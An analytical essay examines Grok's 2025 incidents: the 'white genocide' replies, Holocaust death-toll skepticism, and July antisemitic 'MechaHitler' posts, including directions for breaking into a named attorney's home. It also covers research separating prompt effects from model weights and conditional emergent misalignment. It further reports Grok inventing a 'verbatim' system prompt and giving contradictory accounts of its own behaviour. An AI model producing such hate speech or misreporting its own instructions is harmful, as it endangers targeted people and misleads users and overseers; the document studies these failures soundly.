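The first two observations therefore don't help in choosing. The replies about a "Post Analysis" are good evidence that such a component existed, and the prompt that xAI published for the bot after the incident supports this. That prompt told the model to treat the results "in the response above" as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs, so at least by then, the bot received the output of an earlier step. But this doesn't show that someone tampered with that component.

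The facts in the replies also suggest that Grok's input contained more than an instruction. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users about South African race* quotes a stock passage with a count of 47 to 49 farm murders, and other replies cited a 2025 South African court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the model's training data. According to one reply, Grok had instructions to accept the genocide as real "based on provided facts". Those facts could have come from an inserted analysis, or from an ordinary search that Grok ran because a line in its system prompt had raised the subject.

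xAI's wording tips the balance toward the system prompt, but only slightly, and a mixture of the two is possible. The complete context of a single bad reply, copied from xAI's logs, would have settled the question. It has practical importance, because if Fraser was right, a company could publish its system prompt in full and the instruction would not be in it.

### Grok's account of its own prompt

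The most widely shared evidence for the simpler account came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a screenshot in which the bot gave what it called the "verbatim" instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. Fraser thought that it had, and that Grok had used the available evidence to generate a fair description of what had happened.

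A model can sometimes reproduce its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is in its context and easy to copy. But it produces an invented one by the same process, one likely word after another, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. Asking for the exact instruction presupposes that there is one, and post-training rewards models for giving people what they ask for. The material for an invented answer may also come from the context, since many of the posts and search results Grok read soon discussed the theory that someone had tampered with it. Landymore noticed that in one such conversation Grok cited users' posts and media reports as its evidence.

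A model cannot see instructions that went only to another component, and it has no record of past edits unless pipeline code provides one. Yet Grok told Tufekci that the instruction had entered its prompt before the interactions of May 14, which was almost certainly a guess. It had no better information about the deletions. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that when a user asked about them, Grok replied that the reason was unclear and suggested X's moderation policies.

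Grok's explanations also contradicted one another. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", but told CNBC that it had no programming to promote the topic. A later reply attributed the behavior to an over-weighted subset of its training data.

The text that Tufekci obtained describes Grok's behavior well, but so would an instruction that the model had composed from its own replies. In its answer about Henderson, Grok wrote that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide, which fits poorly with an instruction to accept the claim as real. The actual wording may have been milder, or Grok may have followed it only in part, as happened in February.

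Unprompted remarks carry more weight. Some users who had asked about unrelated subjects got replies that mentioned instructions for Grok to accept the genocide as real, so their questions could not have suggested the answer. These replies are better evidence that an instruction existed, which xAI later confirmed, than of its exact wording. Landymore could not verify all the screenshots, and many of the originals are gone.

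In February, by contrast, several users reported the same line and Babuschkin confirmed it. Outsiders could have looked for similar agreement on May 14 by asking Grok for the instruction in dozens of new threads and comparing the answers. A long passage repeated word for word in every answer would very probably have been copied from Grok's context.

### The Holocaust death-toll replies

On Thursday, May 15, after the South Africa replies had stopped, a user asked Grok how many Jews died in the Holocaust. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources", then said it was skeptical "without primary evidence" because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports the exchange. Grok condemned the genocide in the same reply, but casting doubt on the death toll, which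 extensive documentary evidence supports, is a common form of Holocaust denial.

As of May 19, xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorized change was responsible for Grok's Holocaust skepticism, according to The Decoder. The explanation the press repeated came from Grok itself. On Friday, May 16, it told a user that the May 14 change had caused its skepticism. In other replies quoted by Futurism, it called the original answer "nuanced, not skeptical", then attributed it to a programming error and added that xAI had blamed a rogue employee. The Guardian's story, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* (Kassam, 2025), attributes the explanation to the company in its headline but to Grok in its text.

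The same change could have produced the Holocaust answer. The instruction that Grok gave Tufekci also calls for "more primary data" and for skepticism toward "mainstream narratives" that dismiss claims of white genocide. Grok used nearly the same terms when it questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder suggested that it had applied the same logic to both subjects. The resemblance would be strong evidence if the text were authentic, but if Grok invented the text, the resemblance shows only that Grok tended to write this way.

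There are signs that Grok was inclined to distrust mainstream sources even without the unauthorized edit. In April, a month before the edit, The Decoder found Grok arguing that people apply the word "misinformation" to opinions that just differ from a "mainstream narrative". The prompt that xAI published after the incident, as the approved version, instructed the bot to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model that takes those words literally might question any accepted figure.

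The timing also casts some doubt on the unauthorized change as an explanation for the Holocaust answer. The South Africa replies had ended on Wednesday, and the Holocaust answer came on Thursday. xAI did not publish when it restored the prompt, so part of the change may still have been live, but then it would be strange that Grok had stopped talking about South Africa.

By May 21, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources. xAI could have found the cause by asking Grok the Holocaust question several hundred times with the approved prompt, with that prompt minus its lines on skepticism, and with the unauthorized text restored. If the approved prompt alone had sometimes produced the answer expressing doubt, xAI would have needed to change instructions that had passed its review.

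## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

After the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler on July 8, 2025, xAI said that an update to its pipeline code had accidentally added outdated instructions to the bot's context. It was the third time that year that xAI had attributed a Grok failure to written instructions it had not meant the model to follow, though this time it did not blame an employee. xAI published the instructions and identified the three lines it held responsible, disclosing far more than it had in May. Its explanation did not mention that it had also rewritten Grok's published prompts two days before the worst posts.

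### The order of events

Musk had been complaining about Grok for weeks. According to Saeedy (2025) in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, he accused it on June 17 of "parroting legacy media" because it had told a user that right-wing political violence was more frequent and deadly. He then asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) reports that the suggestions included Holocaust denial. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" but did not describe the improvement.

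The table gives the main events in Pacific time. xAI supplied the times of the code update and the shutdown. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* records when the new prompt lines became public. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* gives the date of the company's explanation.

| Pacific time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
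| Friday, July 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok | Czopek |
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok repeats an antisemitic trope about Hollywood | Axios |
| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 PM | xAI publishes new prompt lines, including one about "politically incorrect" claims | *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 PM | An update to the pipeline code begins to attach old instructions | xAI |
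| Tuesday, July 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies | xAI |
| Tuesday, July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot | xAI |
| Tuesday, July 8, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompts | Saeedy |
| Wednesday, July 9 | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Axios |
| Saturday, July 12 | xAI publishes its explanation | Gold |

Based on these times, the faulty code was live for a little over 16 hours, including at least three hours after xAI's staff had noticed the bad replies.

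### What the bot posted

Much of the abuse began with a hoax. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had mocked the children who died in floods in Texas that weekend. On Tuesday, Grok attached the name to a woman in a screenshot and added an insinuation about Jewish surnames. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the screenshot to what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods.

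When users asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. One user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it approvingly described rounding people up and sending them to camps. In a letter to Musk dated July 21, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues (2025) wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

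The bot also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. A user had apparently tricked it into choosing between that and an antisemitic nickname. In his newsletter post *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered it a poor trick that wouldn't have worked on any other chatbot.

At users' request, Grok also described how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney with a large following on X, and how to assault him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

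Grok did not produce propaganda consistently. Mowshowitz notes that it still blamed Donald Trump for weakening the National Weather Service before the floods, and that it said it opposed genocide when a Jewish user asked. This variation with the audience suggests that context was shaping Grok's answers, since they would have been more consistent if the model had simply acquired new opinions.

### xAI's explanation

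xAI wrote that the July 7 update brought deprecated code, which programmers had retired but not deleted, back into use at a stage before the bot's model received its context. The code appended eleven instructions. Several are mundane, such as leaving out links and replying in the language of the post. Others prescribe an attitude, describing the bot as extremely skeptical of mainstream authority and "maximally based", internet slang for blunt and indifferent to disapproval.

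xAI's engineers then ran ablations to find out which instructions mattered, and the company named three. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told the bot to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information from the original post.

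According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The wording makes this plausible. Suppose three strangers are jeering at a town councilor, and a fourth tags @grok to ask for its opinion. Following the appended lines, the bot would match the tone of the post and jeer too. It would also have to avoid repeating what is already there, and in a hostile thread the easiest thing to add is a harsher insult. Its reply then becomes part of the thread it reads when the next user tags it, so the tone can worsen with each exchange.

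xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This is true of the update, which changed software and left the weights alone. It does not follow that the model played no part in the result. A model could match the informality of a racist thread and still decline to join in the racism, and whether it does so depends largely on its post-training. xAI had identified a trigger, which it called "the root cause".

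Musk's remark on July 9 implicated the model more directly. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". Eagerness to please usually comes from post-training, so if Musk was right, the appended lines exploited a weakness that Grok already had. Musk and xAI agreed that users' posts had steered the bot, which put some of the responsibility on users. xAI wrote that it had disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", but its own code had made the bot easy to abuse.

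### The unpublished ablation results

xAI released no data from its ablations. It did not disclose how often the bot produced hate speech with all eleven instructions in place, how often it did so without them, or how many runs the engineers made. Three lines that can each be present or absent allow eight combinations. xAI did not specify whether one line was enough to cause the abuse or whether it took all three.

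It is also unclear which system prompt the engineers started from. They began to investigate on Tuesday morning, when the prompt published on July 6 was presumably live, and xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from it that night. Tests run before the deletion would have measured the combined effect of the appended instructions and that line, while later tests would have used a different prompt from the one the bot had when it praised Hitler.

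xAI tested the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. Such a check can make a repair look more effective than it is. A thread that draws an abusive reply one time in twenty enters the test set only because that one time occurred, and a single rerun would produce a clean reply 95% of the time even with nothing repaired. Running every thread many times, with and without the appended instructions, would solve this problem. xAI may have done that, but it published no figures.

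The company's statement is also imprecise in places. It quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", wording that appears in none of the eleven instructions. This is probably a paraphrase of the line about tone, but anyone planning a replay test needs the exact text.

### Antisemitic replies before the code update

Grok made antisemitic posts before the update at 11 PM on July 7, so the update cannot have caused all of its antisemitism that week. On July 5, a user wrote that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok listed complaints such as "anti-white stereotypes". When asked whether a particular group was responsible, it replied that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics blamed them for progressive themes. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* also places this exchange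 before the publication of the new prompts. CNN, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*, dates a similar reply about Hollywood to July 6.

Grok had apparently handled this subject better before. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (Belanger, 2025) cites an NBC News report that Grok used to associate claims of "Jewish control" in Hollywood with antisemitic myths.

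In the Saturday exchange, users hinted at a conspiracy and Grok stated what they had implied. xAI attributed similar behavior to the appended instructions, but this exchange took place more than two days before those instructions entered Grok's context.

Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council thought the problem was older still. According to Axios, he pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. Antisemites use the phrase in response to Jewish surnames, but it is also ordinary English, so this is weaker evidence. But Reichlin-Melnick blamed the prompts that Musk had "put in a few days ago" for turning Grok into "an antisemitism machine".

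Grok's weekend replies were much milder than Tuesday's. In the Hollywood thread it attributed the most inflammatory claims to "critics", whereas on Tuesday it praised Hitler in its own voice. Its answers seem to have drifted over the holiday weekend and then become drastically worse on Tuesday. The July 7 update probably triggered Tuesday's escalation, since the praise of Hitler and the threats against Stancil appeared within hours of it, but the update cannot explain the earlier drift.

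### The prompt change of July 6

The prompt lines that xAI published on Sunday instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They also instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were "well substantiated". Most early coverage blamed this second instruction for the antisemitic posts. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, had already attributed a rightward tilt in Grok's answers to the prompt change, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on Tuesday morning in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The New York Times later ran tests and also found Grok's political answers moving to the right, according to a summary by The Decoder.

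But an instruction can move a chatbot to the right without making it praise Hitler. This one permitted only claims with good support, so a careful model would have had no reason to read it as permitting Grok's unsupported claims about Jewish surnames.

The lines xAI removed may have mattered as much as the ones it added. Wyatt Walls, an X user whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the same revision had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results. The May prompt had included a warning like this, that search results were not the bot's own beliefs. Without such a warning, the bot would have been less likely to distance itself from a hateful thread, and the code update then instructed it to reflect the thread's tone, though either change alone might have been fairly harmless.

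Removing the appended instructions would not have revealed this, because xAI had already deleted the warnings. Engineers would have had to restore the warnings, keep the appended instructions, and see whether the abuse stopped.

The timestamp does not establish when the revision went live. Willison noticed that xAI updated its public prompt files by hand, so the new lines could have been live before Sunday afternoon. Mowshowitz quotes a user who said that Grok's answers had changed while the public prompts had not. If the revision was live by Saturday, it could have contributed to the exchange about Hollywood, and eWeek would be right that the offensive posts seemed to have started only after the prompt changes. Hansen, however, dated the change to Monday.

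xAI did not mention the July 6 revision in its statement of July 12. It may have tested the revision and found it harmless. The deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday night is weak evidence against this, since it was an emergency fix. xAI also left the line about media bias in place, according to eWeek.

xAI may have blamed the deprecated code to avoid blaming Musk's wishes. The company had made the revision on purpose, and it closely followed what Musk had been asking for in public since June, whereas nobody at xAI had wanted the deprecated code to run. Such a motive wouldn't make xAI's explanation false, but a complete account would have given some reason for ruling out the revision.

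### How old the deprecated instructions were

xAI called the appended instructions deprecated, implying that they had once been in use. If so, the bot had presumably followed them earlier without praising Hitler, and something else must have been different in July.

Two of the eleven instructions appear word for word in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a copy of the prompts that xAI released on May 16, so part of the set is certainly old. One, the passage about skepticism toward mainstream authority, was in the @grok bot's prompt. The other, "Avoid stating the obvious or simple reactions," was in the prompt for a separate button on X that explains posts. The button's prompt also includes instructions to give "truthful and based insights" and relevant backstory, and the appended set uses similar language. xAI's description of the instructions as leftovers is therefore credible.

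The skepticism passage had been public since May without a comparable incident. This is consistent with xAI's ablations, since the company did not list the passage among the causes. None of the three lines it did blame appears in the May 16 prompts. xAI may have used them before it began publishing its prompts, used them in a part of the software whose instructions it never published, or written them for a version of the bot it never released.

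It matters a lot whether the public bot had used the three lines before the update. If they were live and harmless in, say, April, a later change to the model or to the rest of the prompt must have made them dangerous, and xAI's explanation omits that change. If the update made them live for the first time, there is no earlier period of good behavior to explain. xAI's version records would probably show when its engineers added and removed each line, but the company gave no dates.

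### Abuse that users did not ask for

The historian Angus Johnston challenged the claim that users had manipulated Grok. KnowTechie reports that he pointed to examples in which the bot started the abuse without provocation. If those threads contained no earlier hateful posts, Grok cannot have been mirroring users' hatred in them.

Other reports support him. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok brought up Cindy Steinberg unprompted in other posts and used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without any context. According to CBS News, when users told Grok that it had misidentified the woman in the screenshot, it admitted the mistake several times but then returned to antisemitic remarks about the name, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had only been reflecting the tone of the people correcting it, the remarks would have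 stopped.

xAI's account can explain some of these cases. The company wrote that the update had made the bot susceptible to "existing X user posts", which could include posts from outside the thread. Users told Grok that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, CBS News reported. By Tuesday afternoon many posts on X were about Steinberg, some of them by Grok, and any of these could have entered the context of an unrelated reply.

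An appended instruction to mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post may also have encouraged the bot to raise the subject. With the floods in the news, a loose reading of "related" would have been enough to bring Steinberg into threads where nobody had named her. xAI did not list this instruction among the causes, but its engineers could have missed the effect in neutral threads if they tested mainly threads that were already hostile.

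It is also hard to show from a screenshot that a post was unprovoked. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so the bot may have read more than the visible thread. xAI had the complete contexts and could have answered Johnston by publishing a few, but it published none. Johnston's objection undermines the idea that the bot merely amplified the thread in front of it, but is weaker against the broader claim that the bot absorbed whatever posts reached its context.

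### Whether other models would have done the same

Mowshowitz did not believe that the "politically incorrect" line could have caused the posts by itself. He was "very confident" that adding it to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have led to anything similar, though he was relying on his experience with those models and had not run a test. He was writing on July 9, before xAI's explanation, so he was not discussing the three appended lines that the company later blamed. Those lines are riskier, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread applies to hateful threads as well. Still, the same doubt applies to them, because a more robust model might have followed them without praising Hitler.

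Other experts were less surprised. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text. Neither view conflicts with Mowshowitz's, since models can differ in how easily a sentence makes them reproduce the antisemitism in that text.

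Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had fine-tuned Grok to suit Musk's politics and that this had gone badly wrong. This is conjecture based on circumstantial evidence. Musk had talked in June about retraining Grok, and its answers began to drift soon after he announced an improved version. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, begins to give malicious answers in others. Mowshowitz raised this as a possible factor but did not claim to know how much it had contributed.

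Neither the published prompt lines nor the appended ones explain one reply from the same weekend. When a user asked about Musk's connections to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk, according to Swindle's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. Training on Musk's statements might produce such an answer, but so could a search that returned one of them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) shows that Grok's next version did look up his positions.

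The best evidence against the fine-tuning conjecture is that the private Grok chat was reportedly unaffected. Mowshowitz acknowledged that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong, and xAI wrote that the incident had affected no other service using its models. If the bot and the private chat used the same weights, the weights alone cannot explain their different behavior.

xAI did not disclose whether they did. Private chats also do not begin with a stranger's hostile thread, and bad answers in them are less likely to become public. The comparison therefore favors a cause specific to the bot, but that cause could be the appended instructions, the bot's own system prompt, the posts it read, or a version of the model used only on X.

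The fine-tuning conjecture and xAI's explanation could also both be true. A newly tuned model might have behaved tolerably in private but responded much worse to the appended instructions than its predecessor would have. xAI's engineers could have tested this by giving the same instructions and threads to the version of Grok from before July 4.

Outsiders could not run that comparison without access to both versions, and Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the day after the shutdown. But xAI had published the appended instructions, so anyone could give them to another company's model, show it a hostile thread and count the abusive replies.

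## Experiments that separate the prompt from the model

Researchers can measure how much a prompt contributes to a chatbot's behavior by changing the prompt while keeping the model the same, or vice versa. Four studies published between September 2025 and July 2026 used one or both methods, and three tested versions of Grok. None reproduced Grok's July 2025 posts, although one gave another company's model two of the prompt lines that xAI had blamed for those posts.

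Most of the tests used an API, which lets programmers send text to a model and receive its reply without going through the consumer app. Researchers write the system prompt themselves, so they can test the model with an old prompt or none at all.

### Grok's old prompts and 41 political questions

In September 2025, The New York Times published a replay test of Grok's prompts in "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image" (title as given by WUSF, 2025). Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they put the questions to Grok through its API with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of responses,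 which implies that the reporters asked each question repeatedly.

The earliest of these prompts was from May 16, which xAI had published after the "white genocide" replies. When the reporters asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with this prompt said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which permitted "politically incorrect" claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk had accused Grok in June of parroting the media on this subject.

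heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update moved Grok's answers clearly to the left immediately after the antisemitic posts, and that xAI reversed the shift within days. The update presumably deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the night of July 8. On July 11, xAI instructed Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 8, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the July 11 prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

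On July 15, xAI restored an earlier version of the prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, within a week of withdrawing that permission in an emergency. This suggests that the company did not consider the permission dangerous by itself.

By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

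The test is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift Grok's political answers, provided that the API used the same weights each time. It also shows that the prompt alone did not determine those answers. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer on that subject also depends on its training. That may be why the same edits moved the answers in opposite directions on different subjects.

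The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's political slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The unprompted version's neutral answers support this, but the test is weaker evidence about the antisemitic posts, because it used survey questions rather than hostile threads and the published prompts did not include the appended instructions that xAI blamed.

Replaying a prompt can also miss search results that influenced the model's answer. In July 2025, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler" (recorded by Willison). Replaying the right prompt without those search results would probably have produced a harmless answer.

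Public changes in Grok's answers are weaker evidence than the replay because they rule out fewer causes. WUSF describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates". A prompt edit would explain an overnight change well, but xAI could also have changed the search results or switched to another model.

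The Times did not give Grok's prompts to other companies' models, so its results cover only model A in the earlier two-model example.

### A statistical test for a changed prompt

The Times had to judge where each answer fell between left and right. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested a method that does not require this judgment. It adapted a technique that Levin and colleagues developed to detect whether someone was using a copied system prompt.

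The researcher asks a chatbot the same set of questions on two occasions, several times each, and converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Averaging the vectors from each occasion gives two points, and their cosine similarity measures how closely they align. The researcher then shuffles the answers to each question at random between the two occasions and calculates the similarity again. After many shuffles, the p-value is

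p = (shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower) / (all shuffles).

If the prompt was the same both times, shuffling makes little difference, and the real similarity will look typical. If the prompt changed, shuffling mixes two kinds of answer and makes the groups more alike, so the real similarity will look unusually low. For example, if only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one, p is 0.004. This is below Kröger and Barkett's threshold of 0.05, so the method detects a change.

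The Grok experiment compared the system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 with a copy edited for the test to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The edit added one instruction and rewrote four others. The five test questions covered subjects such as school prayer and whether companies should take political stances, and none mentioned Christianity by name. The method detected the edited prompt in all 37 comparisons that included it and raised no false alarms in the 13 that used the same prompt twice.

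These results are less impressive than a perfect score suggests. All 37 detections involve a single, fairly large edit, so they don't show how small an edit the method could catch in a prompt of this length. With a 5% false alarm rate, 13 comparisons would produce no false alarms about half the time. Tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with many different short prompts, give more reason for confidence. The method missed at most 4 of 77 prompts with a religious bias, and at most one of about 62 that told the model to sympathize with a conspiracy theory without mentioning it.

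The method detects that answers have changed, but not in which direction or by how much. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger a detection. Their "neutral" prompt also contained two lines from the July 6 revision, one on media bias and one on "politically incorrect" claims. The experiment therefore measured a further shift away from a prompt that critics already considered slanted.

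The test also assumes that the model stays the same. On a public chatbot, a retrained model or different search results could produce a positive result just as easily as a new prompt, so the test is more useful for dating a change than for explaining it. Daily samples from the @grok bot in early July 2025 might have shown whether its behavior changed before xAI published the revised prompt on the afternoon of July 6. That would have helped establish whether the revision could have contributed to the exchange about Hollywood the day before.

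### One claim, two ways to reach Grok

The pseudo-science study, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026), began with a reply by Grok on X that mentioned "native interests" in a discussion of European student exchanges. In the conversation that followed, Grok cited Frank Salter, whose ethnonationalist theories mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. The study examined whether other models would treat such ideas as credible, and whether that depended on how users reached the model.

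The researchers wrote a short statement in Salter's style. It extends kin selection, the accepted idea that evolution can favor helping relatives, to whole populations, whose "genetic continuity" is supposedly eroded by migration. The extension fails because people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people from different groups do. The researchers asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The models also rated two control statements, and all of them gave a textbook account of natural selection 95 or higher and a discredited theory of inheritance 5 or lower.

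The researchers repeated the test on four occasions, using both the API and the free web interface. The table gives Grok's average scores for the ethnonationalist statement.

| Dates | Grok 4, API | Web interface | Grok 4.1 Fast, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3, 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 (as Grok 4) | Not tested |
| November 8 to 11, 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 (as Grok 4) | Not tested |
| November 23 to 24, 2025 | 24.2 | 71.7 (as Grok 4.1 Fast) | 74.8 |
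| February 14 to 15, 2026 | 24.2 | 5.5 (as Grok 4.1 Fast) | 75.0 |

The first two rows suggest that the cause was in deployment, meaning everything a company puts between the user and the model's weights. In late October, Grok 4's web scores ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled at around 71, while the API average had not changed. If xAI had retrained Grok 4 and used the new weights everywhere, the API score would have changed too. Something that affected only web users must have changed, such as a system prompt, a filter or the choice of model. On November 7, Musk reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. xAI published no explanation.

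The last column suggests that the model was the cause. Through the API, the researchers gave every model the same instructions and statement, without the prompts that xAI uses in its consumer products. Grok 4.1 Fast still scored about 75 and the earlier Grok 4 Fast 70, whereas Grok 3 scored 30 and Grok 4 about 24. Models from other companies scored between 15 and 45 in the same round. Since the visible text was identical, the difference most likely came from the weights. xAI could have added hidden instructions only to requests for the Fast models, but the study contains no sign that it did.

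The high API scores also suggest another explanation for the November change: xAI may have quietly begun sending web users' questions to Grok 4 Fast while the page still said Grok 4. The scores are consistent with this. After the change, the web interface gave an average of 71.0 with hardly any variation, and Grok 4 Fast gave exactly 70 in all 20 API runs later that month. Such a deployment decision would change the model answering the questions without requiring any edit to a prompt.

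Scarso and colleagues had no access to xAI's internal documentation, so they could not see which model had answered or which instructions it had received. To test whether the prompt or the model explained the change, someone with the November prompt could have given it to Grok 4 through the API and checked whether the score rose from about 25 to about 71.

By February, the web score for Grok 4.1 Fast had dropped to 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and to 40 and 42 in the other two, while the API average was 75. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because one reply gave 40 and then added a 0. But Grok still rated a control statement, the textbook account of natural selection, correctly, which is evidence against a general breakdown. An instruction or filter aimed at racist claims could have produced zeros for the ethnonationalist statement alone.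 The gap between the web and API scores also suggests a cause in deployment, as long as the name "Grok 4.1 Fast" referred to the same weights on the web and in the API.

Other companies' models also behaved differently on the web. In November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend it scientific credibility. Through the API, the same version rated it 25 every time. Gemini 3 Pro rated it 15 through the API in February but about 36 on the web. Some models responded more favorably to the claim on the web, and others less favorably.

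In the study's API tests, which held the researchers' instructions constant, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast each kept almost the same average between November and February, and the two models' averages were about 50 points apart. These results suggest that a chatbot's stance on such claims is more stable than the study concludes. A better conclusion is that the weights give a model a fairly stable tendency when the context is fixed, and that deployment can override it. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one statement and four short periods with unobserved gaps between them.

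*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a smaller comparison on abortion, also found a difference between models that received the same script. It compares 250 conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July, in which simulated users described their political identity. With strongly liberal users, the average stance score was 9.2 for Grok 3 and 4.4 for Grok 4.3. With moderately liberal users, it was 5.05 for both. The averages include only replies that gave an answer, which for strongly liberal users meant 34 of 150 from Grok 3 and 44 of 150 from Grok 4.3. A single AI judge assigned all the scores. The results therefore suggest a gap between the models, but its size is uncertain.

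### A disposition that only some prompts bring out

In these studies, the prompt and the model each made a difference. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where bad behavior needs both. It looked at attempts to prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave maliciously more broadly. After these attempts, models showed little or no malicious behavior on the usual tests, but they often behaved maliciously again when a prompt resembled something in their training.

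In one of their experiments, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The training data associated fish with harm but contained nothing about boredom or trips.

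Another experiment resembles the events of July 2025. The researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Every training example included a system prompt that described the model as a "malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model a reason for the bad code, making it less likely to learn malice as a general trait. With no system prompt, the copies behaved well on eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then asked the same questions with various system prompts.

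One of these prompts combined two of the three lines that xAI's ablations had identified, using the same wording as xAI's statement. One line was about not being afraid to offend people and the other was about reflecting the tone of the post. This prompt produced an especially high rate of malicious answers in the copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, but none in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in copies trained on secure code. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which is close to Musk's own description of Grok, produced malicious answers in the copies trained on insecure code.

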